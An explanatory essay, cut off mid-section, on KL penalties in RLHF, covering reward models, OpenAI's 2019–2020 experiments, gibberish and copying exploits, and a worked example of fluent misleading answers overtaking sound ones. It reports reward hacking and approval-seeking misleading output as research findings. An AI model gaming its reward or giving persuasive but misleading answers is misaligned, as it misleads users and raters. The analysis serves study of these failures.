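# KL penalties in training from human feedback, and the change from gibberish exploits to persuasive ones

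## How models are trained on human preferences, and why drift is penalised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people rate its responses more highly. People compare samples of the model's writing, a second neural network learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards text that the second network scores highly. The score is only a proxy for quality, so a model can score highly without writing anything good. Early systems trained on the score alone drifted into repetitive gibberish. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which is subtracted from the score and grows as the model moves away from its starting version. The penalty for gibberish then outweighs its score, but fluent text that wins more approval than it deserves may still score well after the penalty.

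### From comparisons to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The product of these probabilities over a whole response is the probability that the model writes exactly that response. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*, and here the action is the entire response. Training changes the probabilities, and the distance between the old and new models can be defined exactly because both are distributions.

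Two OpenAI papers set the pattern for training language models on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked on Reddit summaries again, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters.

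Training has three steps. In the first, people called *raters* judge responses. Raters in the 2019 study picked the best of four responses to a prompt, and those in the 2020 study picked the better of two. Ziegler and colleagues had first tried asking for marks from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their marks drifted as the policy's writing changed. Choices were easier to check. The style tasks needed about 5,000 choices, while summarisation took 60,000.

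Next comes the *reward model*. It begins as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x,y), for a prompt and a response. If a rater preferred response y₁ to response y₀, fitting the reward model means minimising this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

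The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that the rater picks y₁. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a one-point lead for y₁ gives 73 per cent, and a three-point lead gives 95 per cent. The loss on a comparison is about 3.05 if the reward model scored the losing response three points higher, and about 0.05 if it scored the winner three points higher. Only differences affect the loss, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's own samples. The loss also involves only responses that raters compared, so the reward model's scores for very different text depend on how the network happens to generalise.

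In the third step, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO in both papers) makes responses more probable when they score better than expected. The score is called the *proxy reward* because, as Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, it is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs. In a 2019 training run, a reward model trained on at most 60,000 human choices scored two million responses, so almost every score was a prediction about text that no rater had read.

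### Measuring drift

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed *reference policy*, usually the model that training started from:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mathrm{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mathrm{ref}(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence is calculated by drawing responses from the trained policy, working out how many times likelier training has made each one, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

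Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B. The reference policy answers A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and training brings the policy to an even split. A has become less likely and contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.29. B has become five times as likely and contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.80. The KL divergence is their sum, 0.51 nats. If training continues until the policy always answers B, the divergence rises to ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If the reference policy never answered B, any use of B would make the divergence infinite. The divergence also depends on which policy is the reference. Moving from an even split to 90–10 gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51.

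For real responses, the logarithms add up token by token. Ziegler and colleagues held their cheerful-style policy at a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy, with continuations of 24 tokens. A typical continuation from the trained policy was therefore about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) more likely under that policy than under the reference policy, or about one and a half times more likely per token.

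The training objective sets this drift against the reward:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mathrm{ref})$$

The coefficient β is the price of a nat. Since the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, training can charge each response separately, and this is what both OpenAI papers did:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mathrm{ref}(y|x)}$$

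The penalty is zero for a response whose probability hasn't changed and negative for one that has become less likely, which raises its reward. The 2019 experiments used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. Because the scores had a variance of 1 on the starting model's samples, a response that has become e¹⁰ times likelier loses one standard deviation of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations at β = 0.03. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty has a known formula, which multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

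Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they set a target KL divergence instead, raising β when the policy was above the target and lowering it when the policy was below. This treats the penalty as a *KL budget*. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for a suitable coefficient, the penalised problem is the standard reformulation of maximising reward subject to a limit on KL divergence.

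### Why charge for drift at all

The KL penalty predates its use with human raters. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write melodies, first on existing music and then by reinforcement learning on hand-written rules of music theory. Because no set of rules captures what makes a tune good, they penalised KL divergence from the network produced by the first stage, so that the rules could correct its output without erasing what it had learned from real music. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the method and gave three purposes for it, two of which reappear in the 2020 paper.

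One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. If raters have seen only the reference policy's responses, the reward model has learned only from those, but during training it has to score whatever the new policy produces. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes this mismatch formally. The reward model's error is averaged over the reference policy's responses, while the errors that cause harm are those on the trained policy's responses. Keeping the two distributions close limits how much larger the average error can be on the trained policy's responses, at least if the reward model has no enormous errors on rare responses. The other way to deal with the mismatch is to collect new comparisons. In their "online" runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting choices on the current policy's output and retrained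 the reward model 19 times during training, which mattered for summaries but made little difference to the style tasks.

The penalty is also there to preserve variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show why reward alone destroys it. Expected reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, and that stays true even if the reward is a perfect measure of what people want. A KL term changes the calculation because it splits into two parts, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out:

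$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mathrm{ref}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log \mathrm{ref}(y|x)$$

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. So the penalty is smaller when the policy's responses are more spread out, and when the reference policy gives those responses high probability.

It is less clear how well the penalty preserves variety in practice, and most of the recent evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers rather than from human ratings. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps falling without a KL term, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), by contrast, found that models trained with the standard penalty settled on a single style of solution. Both results are consistent with the formula, because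 a policy can lose a good deal of variety while its KL divergence stays small. If it drops responses that account for half of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Total collapse onto one long response produces a much larger penalty. Results also vary by task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried a strong penalty (β = 0.3) on several tasks. On a planning task, the answers stayed about as varied as the initial policy's and accuracy held up. On another task, the policy solved only 21 per cent of problems within eight attempts, against 82 per cent for a rival method.

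The third purpose applied only to the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters which continuation was the most positive and happy, or the most vividly descriptive, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty was therefore part of the definition of these tasks, because it covered aspects of quality that the reward left out.

### Two gaps between the score and quality

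Call the quality the designers intend *true quality*, q. Call the approval a rater would give h, and the proxy reward r, all on one scale. The amount by which a response is overscored then splits in two:

$$r - q = (r - h) + (h - q)$$

The first gap, r − h, is the reward model's error in predicting the rater, and the second, h − q, is the rater's error in judging the response. When a string of gibberish gets a high score, the error is entirely in r − h, since any rater who read it would reject it. A confident falsehood that a rater believes is an error in h − q, and a reward model that scores it highly has predicted the rater correctly.

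Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then looked at the edits that also shortened the summary. Human evaluators preferred these edited versions 76.4 per cent of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, the same size as the largest policy, preferred them only 62.6 per cent of the time, because it had learned a bias towards longer summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 per cent, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 per cent. Even correct labels don't guarantee a good reward model. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) stress that many different functions can fit the same set of choices and may differ on everything else.

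In the 2019 paper, raters preferred the trained policy's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, but the policy was mostly copying whole sentences from the posts. Copied sentences are usually true, and checking for copying is quick, so Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were relying on that check as a shortcut. They concluded that the raters had not been judging the quality that the designers had in mind. For the 2020 paper, OpenAI trained its raters more closely, and they agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent).

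That is an improvement, but it only makes raters agree more with researchers, who can also be wrong. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They also describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, because its raters saw only a flat image and could not tell that it wasn't grasping the object.

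The standard that q represents could be the designers' or the raters'. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes different roles that raters' judgements might play. In the role Coyne calls "extension", raters extend the designers' own judgement about what outputs should be. Stiennon and colleagues used raters in this way. They defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. If raters instead had the authority to decide what counts as good, part of the second gap would disappear by definition, though a rater fooled by a false statement would presumably still want to know.

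The KL penalty depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so it measures neither gap. A response that has become a thousand times more likely gets the same penalty whether it is a real improvement, exploits a blind spot of the reward model or successfully deceives raters. The penalty indirectly helps with the reward model's errors, because the reward model tends to be more accurate near the text it was trained on. Staying near the reference policy gives no similar assurance that raters will judge correctly. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 news summaries from their reference policy, the model before training on human feedback, only 6 were accurate. Wang and colleagues call the penalty a last-resort hedge, since it limits the damage an imperfect reward can do without improving the reward.

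A code change at OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy trained towards the lowest ratings. The same bug flipped the sign of the KL term in a way that still kept the policy close to natural language. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote fluent text of only that kind, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it had finished.

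## Text produced with and without the penalty

If OpenAI's sign-flip bug had reversed only the reward, the usual result would have been incoherent text, as Ziegler and colleagues point out. Their paper doesn't print the faulty code. *the true story of how gpt 2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by a writer called Jai, suggests that a researcher may have deleted one minus sign from code that the program used twice, once for the penalty and once for the total. On that reading, the reward for each response changed like this:

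$$\begin{aligned}
\text{intended:}\quad & r - \beta \log(\pi/\mathrm{ref})\\
\text{total reversed:}\quad & -r + \beta \log(\pi/\mathrm{ref})\\
\text{total and penalty both reversed:}\quad & -r - \beta \log(\pi/\mathrm{ref})
\end{aligned}$$

Reversing only the sign of the total would have rewarded the policy for low scores and for moving away from ordinary language, which leads to nonsense. When the penalty's own sign is reversed too, it has changed sign twice and works as designed, so training favors the lowest-scoring text that stays close to the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested that training should have a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that a rater could halt a run like this one.

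So the penalty can keep text fluent even when the reward favours the worst text the raters know of. The same paper also reports one experiment with no penalty at all.

### A reward from a classifier, with no penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on a large collection of novels, then had it continue excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens by writing the next 24. In this experiment, the reward for the result came from a small separate network instead of from raters. The network was trained on Amazon reviews to tell favourable text from unfavourable text, and its score was the logarithm of the odds that a text was favourable. A score of 0 meant even odds, and a score of 3 meant odds of about 20 to 1.

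Without a penalty, the average score reached about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97 per cent probability of being favourable, but the text was worthless. The paper prints two samples for each of three excerpts, and all six are identical: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They are identical even though one excerpt was about a woman's love for a man who had given her a great deal and another was about someone who might not have been aboard an aircraft that exploded.

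Ziegler and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for entropy, with a target of 30 nats, which is the entropy of choosing uniformly at random from about ten trillion continuations. The new samples differed from one another, but they were all still gibberish, mostly assembled from "instantly", "Liam" and "Love this ride". The average score was again about 8.

An entropy bonus supplies only one of the two parts of the KL penalty. It omits the part that penalizes text with a low probability under the reference policy. The classifier evidently gave high scores to a huge number of nonsense strings, and the bonus spread the policy across them. In this experiment, at least, encouraging variety did not prevent gibberish, and the comparison with the reference policy was the part of the penalty that mattered.

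With the full KL penalty, the same classifier led to readable prose, but the flaws in the reward were still visible. In one sample, just after a woman has risen to her feet "as calmly as possible", a character announces, "I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." Another sample ends with "I love that story. You should read it again." The grammar is fine, but the characters sound like satisfied customers from the reviews the classifier was trained on. Raters preferred a policy trained on people's own choices to this one in 77 per cent of excerpts.

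This is the closest the paper comes to a controlled comparison, since the task and the reward were the same with and without the penalty. The change was also gradual. When Ziegler and colleagues let a smaller GPT-2 policy (124 million parameters) drift further, its scores rose and its text became less natural.

The classifier also simulated a rater by selecting the best of several continuations. A reward model learned from these selections, and the policy trained on the reward model. With the KL divergence held near 8 nats and 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, this policy scored nearly as well on the classifier as a policy trained directly on the classifier. Within that limit, the reward model's errors in predicting the classifier's choices did little harm. The paper doesn't report the same test without a limit on KL divergence.

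The reward for these samples came from a classifier of product reviews rather than a reward model trained on raters' choices. The classifier wasn't trained to give broken fiction a low score, and nobody corrected its mistakes. A reward model trained on raters' choices could easily make similar mistakes, but these samples don't show that it does.

### Melodies, molecules and chatbots

The work that introduced the penalty to sequence models had already compared training with and without it. In their melody experiments, Jaques and colleagues included a network trained only on the rules of music theory, with no penalty for moving away from the original network. It learned the rules, but by the end of training the original network gave its notes an average probability of only about 0.026, or 1 in 38. There were 38 possible notes and actions, so by this measure the melodies were close to random.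 Listeners did not rate these melodies, but they did rate those from the networks that combined the rules with the original network's probabilities, and preferred them to the original network's own.

The repetition in this case came from the original network. About 63 per cent of its notes fell in stretches that repeated a note too often, and training with the rules and the penalty reduced this to nearly zero. So repetitive output is not always a sign that a network has learned to exploit a reward.

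A second experiment, on molecules, gave a less reassuring result. The network wrote chemical formulas as strings of letters, and the reward measured whether a molecule was valid, easy to make and suitable as a drug. Jaques and colleagues noticed that the network could exploit the reward by writing the one-letter molecule "N" over and over, or a long run of C's, for carbon, so they blocked both tricks with hand-written rules. The final network, trained with the penalty, still favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Its molecules were easier to make and more often valid, but their overall drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although that score was part of the reward. Carbon is very common in real molecules, so the original network already gave it a high probability and the penalty did little to discourage it. The penalty can fail to prevent even a crude, repetitive exploit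 if the reference policy already makes that output likely.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, then tried the penalty on chatbots. They recorded 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 bots, and trained new bots on rewards calculated from the recordings. Most of the rewards measured the user's reaction, such as the sentiment of the reply or the number of times the user typed "ha", but one rewarded the bot for asking questions.

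A bot trained without the penalty asked a question on every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?" Bots trained on the same rewards with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became cheerful and polite. One answered "what's up?" with "i'm so happy that you're not alone". People who talked to the bots rated them on seven-point scales. In the most direct comparison, the penalty raised the average fluency rating from 2.36 to 3.24 and the average quality rating from 1.87 to 2.38. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later version of the work, also found a significant advantage for the penalised bots.

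The reward for questions was not enough by itself to cause the babble. Jaques and colleagues trained eight bots with the penalty, each on a single reward, and the bot rewarded only for asking questions had the highest fluency rating (4.31).

These were still poor chatbots, since the best of the penalised bots trained on the combined rewards scored 2.60 out of 7 for quality. According to a footnote, users reacted more positively to the penalised bots than to the model they started from, but did not rate their quality any higher. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to rewards that didn't cover everything that makes a conversation good. It is an early and mild case of fluent text, in this case polite text, raising a score without a matching rise in quality.

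In later experiments, removing or weakening the penalty did not always lead to gibberish. *SuperHF* (2023) describes LLaMA models trained against a reward model with different penalties. With no penalty, the model reached the highest rewards by giving very similar answers to everything. With a coefficient of 0.35, the rewards were slightly lower and the answers stayed about as varied as the starting model's. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the reward was a pass-or-fail check of factual accuracy. When the coefficient was as low as 0.001, the model wrote short, uninformative answers, which left little room for factual errors.

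Those answers would be useless to a reader, though each sentence could be good English. The text a lightly penalised policy writes seems to depend on what its reward fails to measure. The review classifier didn't measure whether text made sense, and the accuracy check apparently didn't require answers to contain much information.

### Penalised training on raters' choices

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty in all their main experiments with raters. On the style tasks they held the KL divergence at 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for descriptive text, and the results looked like fiction. Raters preferred the trained policy to the starting model 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for descriptiveness. Seven of the paper's nine sample continuations from the cheerful policy mention a smile, while none of the nine from the starting model does. This habit is narrow,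 but it is hard to call it an exploit because the raters had asked for positive and happy text.

In the summarization experiments, the KL penalty applied throughout. The policies read up to 500 tokens of a Reddit post or news article and wrote up to 75 tokens. OpenAI's account of the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the share of sentences in each kind of summary that don't appear in the source. The table subtracts those figures from 100% to show how much each model copied. It also shows how many of the 30 summaries on each dataset the researchers judged accurate, meaning that the source supported everything in them.

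| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on raters' choices | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human-written summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation first, then raters' choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
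| Human-written | 1% | 3% | not counted | not counted |

Ziegler and colleagues call the policy trained on raters' choices a "smart copier". It was selective about which sentences it copied. It copied the first three words of 28 per cent of Reddit posts, but of only 0.2 per cent of posts that opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". The starting model also avoided greetings, so this isn't evidence that the reward model had learned to recognise a good place to copy from.

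Raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time on Reddit and 84 per cent on news. A rule that just copies the first three sentences of the source text, and needs no training, did even better against the human-written summaries, winning 97 per cent of the time on Reddit and 89 per cent on news. It also beat the trained policy, by 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

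Raters were right to reject some of the human-written summaries. Reddit posters wrote their own, and one quoted in the paper reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". But OpenAI reports that when the researchers made their own comparisons, they disagreed with the raters and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying. On this account, the starting model sometimes copied, its copied sentences were true, raters following their instructions picked them, and training made copying more common.

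That can't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries that were also accurate. The other explanation is the suspected shortcut, which OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it". The written instructions may have encouraged this shortcut. Raters needed judgement to assess whether a summary was useful and stated the important points accurately, as a good one was supposed to. The main test for a bad summary was whether it included information that wasn't in the source, and raters could see at a glance that a copied sentence didn't.

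Agreement rates are consistent with the raters having used a shortcut, but they don't prove it. Two people choosing at random from four summaries would agree 25 per cent of the time. On Reddit summaries, two raters agreed 46 per cent of the time (±2 points), a rater and a researcher 38 per cent (±5), and two researchers 61 per cent. If the raters had only been applying the researchers' standard less carefully, they should have agreed with researchers at least as often as with each other. This is roughly what happened on the cheerful-style task, where raters agreed with each other 38 per cent of the time and with researchers 44 per cent. On summaries, the raters seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not. However, the samples are small, and all the summaries in this check came from the starting model, which rarely copied.

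Scale AI, the company that supplied the raters, screened its freelancers with test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed. Those questions used the starting model's writing, so they became easy to tell apart from the real work as the policy changed. Raters could have judged the tests carefully and rushed through everything else. OpenAI also needed labels back within about half an hour, which made checking harder. Problems with the data often became apparent only after a training run had ended.

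Copying also made the summaries far more truthful. The sample was only 30 summaries, but a rise from 6 accurate ones to 26 or 29 is much too large to be luck. The policy won more approval than its summaries deserved because raters overvalued copying, not because the summaries made them believe anything false. Of the two gaps between score and quality, this was mostly the one in the raters' judgement, so even a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would have rewarded copying.

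The penalty did not prevent copying, which the starting model already did. That earlier habit can't fully explain the result, though. The model trained to imitate human-written summaries copied 16 per cent of news sentences, against 8 per cent for the starting model, yet further training on raters' choices raised its rate only to 30 per cent, while the starting model's rose to 98 per cent. Ziegler and colleagues don't explain the difference. Raters preferred the model that ended up copying more by 80 to 20 on Reddit and 74 to 26 on news, so they did not want the lighter copying.

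The paper's experiments don't show that the penalty turned gibberish into copying, because no summariser was trained without a penalty. The gibberish appeared when the reward came from a review classifier scoring fiction, and the copying appeared when it came from a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. The task and the source of the reward changed along with the penalty. The main summarisation runs also had another defence against gibberish, since raters kept judging new samples during training and would soon have rejected nonsense if it had started to score well. With a steady supply of new judgements, a summariser with no penalty might also have ended up copying.

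One result suggests that the raters weren't the only thing preventing gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues also trained summarisers with the penalty but with choices collected only on the starting model's samples, so no rater could correct the policy during training. Raters preferred the summaries from the main runs about 65 per cent of the time, but Ziegler and colleagues criticise the other summaries for inaccuracy and don't mention gibberish. The paper doesn't include the run needed to settle the matter, which would train this summariser with the penalty removed and everything else the same.

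The copying has also been hard to reproduce. In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), engineers rebuilt OpenAI's code and matched its training curves on the style tasks almost exactly. For summaries, they ran OpenAI's original program and the reward went up, but they struggled to get the selective copying that Ziegler and colleagues had described, and the sample outputs suggested some kind of overfitting. Some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so they had to use substitutes, and a single run took almost four days. With so few runs on either side, it's unclear whether this training usually leads to copying or OpenAI just happened to get that result.

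## Which exploits the penalty makes expensive and which it leaves cheap

OpenAI's experiments do not settle whether the penalty kept gibberish out of the summaries, but we can answer a simpler version of the question mathematically. If training maximised the penalised reward exactly, a short formula would give the probability of every response, including gibberish, from only the reward model, the reference policy and the coefficient β.

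### The best policy for a given penalty

For a single prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mathrm{ref}(y|x)}\right]$$

Since r is the same as β log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mathrm{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to 1 over all responses. Call their sum Z. Dividing by Z turns them into a proper distribution:

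$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives the derivation in this form, but the formula is much older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work on control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

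Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the weight of the new evidence, which counts for more when β is small. A response with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever its score, but this rules out almost no responses because a language model gives nearly every string some probability.

For exploits, the most useful version of the formula comes from taking logarithms:

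$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mathrm{ref}(y|x)} = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z$$

The left-hand side is the penalty on a response, which is β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the response has become. Doubling a response's probability incurs a penalty of 0.69β, whether it goes from 40 to 80 per cent or from one in a billion to two in a billion. The term β log Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so under the best policy the reward minus the penalty is also the same for each of them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this equation to train a policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The method aims at the same best policy, so in theory the same penalties apply.

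Comparing two responses removes Z altogether:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\mathrm{ref}(y_1|x)}{\mathrm{ref}(y_2|x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

If the reference policy gives two outputs the same probability, the proxy reward alone determines which becomes more common, as *GARDO* (2025) points out for image generators.

### Three responses at different penalties

Suppose a prompt allows three responses. A sound answer has a reference probability of 0.9 and a reward of 1. A fluent but misleading answer has a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward of 3. A string of gibberish has a reference probability of e^−1000 and a reward of 50. That probability is roughly the chance of producing a particular 96-token string by picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000.

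These numbers are illustrative. By the reward model's formula, the misleading answer's two-point lead means a rater would choose it over the sound one 88 per cent of the time. The calculation is the same whether or not that prediction is right.

At β = 1, the sound answer has a weight of 0.9 × e¹, or 2.45, and the misleading answer has a weight of 0.1 × e³, or 2.01. The gibberish has a weight of e^−950. Dividing by the total gives the misleading answer 45 per cent of the probability. The same calculation for other values of β gives this table, in which 0% means a probability too small to show:

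| β | Sound answer | Misleading answer | Gibberish | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 86% | 0% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |
| 0.048 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |
| 0.047 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 909 |

As the penalty weakens, the fluent exploit appears before the gibberish one. The fluent but misleading answer becomes more likely than the sound one at β = 0.91. Gibberish still has a probability of only about one in 110 million at β = 0.048, then abruptly takes over at a β of about 0.047.

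The table also shows that when designers respond to gibberish by strengthening the penalty from β = 0.047 to β = 0.048, the misleading answer replaces the gibberish. Reducing the misleading answer to 12 per cent takes β = 10, and at that strength training hardly changes the policy.

The order depends on the numbers. As β falls, response B overtakes response A when

$$\beta < \frac{r_B - r_A}{\log(\mathrm{ref}_A/\mathrm{ref}_B)}$$

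Ziegler and colleagues' review classifier gave nonsense an average score of 8. If the gibberish scored 8 here, it would overtake the misleading answer only when β fell to 0.005. It would have to score about 911 to overtake the sound answer at the same β as the misleading answer does. A reward model would make errors that large only if its errors were very heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

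Real prompts also allow many wordings of each kind of response. Responses with equal rewards behave like a single response with their combined reference probability, so an exploit can be common even if each wording of it is rare. If a kind of response has a combined reference probability of p, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) nats from the reference policy. That is 4.6 nats for something the reference policy does once in a hundred responses. Ziegler and colleagues' limit of 10 nats for cheerful text would allow a complete switch to anything the reference policy does at least once in 22,000 responses.

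Training doesn't reach the exact optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that Korbak and colleagues' result describes where penalised training ends up in the limit, so it is only suggestive about real runs. A policy also has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it, and a gibberish string with a probability of e^−1000 will never turn up by chance. Training could only reach it through a series of more likely strings whose scores kept improving.

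These penalties also depend on the reference policy staying fixed. If developers replace it with the current policy partway through training, the penalty restarts from zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that training to the optimum k times with such resets gives the same policy as training once with β divided by k. In the example, two rounds at β = 1 give the misleading answer a probability of 86 per cent, just as one round at β = 0.5 does. The first round moves the policy 0.41 nats from its reference and the second moves it 0.36 nats from the new one, but the total drift from the original is 1.58 nats. In that paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar reward model scores, but the policies trained with resets had much better true quality. The formula doesn't account for this difference, so the path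 of training evidently matters too.

### Why wording costs more than truth

The penalty is a sum over tokens, and each token's contribution depends only on the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy give it. In *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Na, Na and colleagues (2026) give the example of a picture of a small cat. The reference policy outputs "cat", one trained policy outputs "kitten" and another outputs "table". Although "kitten" is nearly right and "table" is absurd, both words receive the same penalty if the reference policy gives them the same low probability.

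A single token can also decide whether a long answer is true. For example, in a 200-token answer that recommends a drug dose, the reference policy might write the right number 90 per cent of the time and a particular wrong number 5 per cent of the time. A policy that always writes that wrong number has a KL divergence of log 20, or 3 nats, from the reference. Another policy always gives the right dose but has a slightly unusual style, so that each token is typically 10 per cent more likely than under the reference policy. Its divergence is 200 × log 1.1, or 19 nats, six times that of the policy with the dangerous answer.

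The KL penalty gives some protection against false statements. If the reference policy wrote the wrong number only once in a million times, always writing it would add 14 nats to the KL divergence. This protection depends on the reference policy's accuracy on that particular point, so it is weakest where the reference policy is unsure, which is often where a reader is unsure too. Leaving out an awkward fact can be penalized even less, because ordinary writing leaves things out all the time.

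The KL penalty also does not depend on the purpose of the text. A long plan to win approval could consist entirely of likely sentences, and the penalty would depend only on how much more likely training had made that sequence.

Na and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between tokens and treats tokens with similar meanings as closer together. On a dialogue task with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this won more comparisons than the KL penalty did. It would penalize replacing "cat" with "kitten" less than replacing it with "table", but it doesn't directly address misleading answers. Two doses of the same drug are close in meaning, and so, by many measures, are "safe" and "unsafe", so swapping one for the other may add only a small penalty.

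### The reference policy's own mix of exploits

In the example, the misleading answer became more likely relative to the sound one because it scored higher. If both had scored 3, the exponential factors would have cancelled, and the odds between them would have stayed at nine to one for every value of β. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the consequences of this when the reward comes from an automatic checker, or verifier, that accepts some wrong answers.

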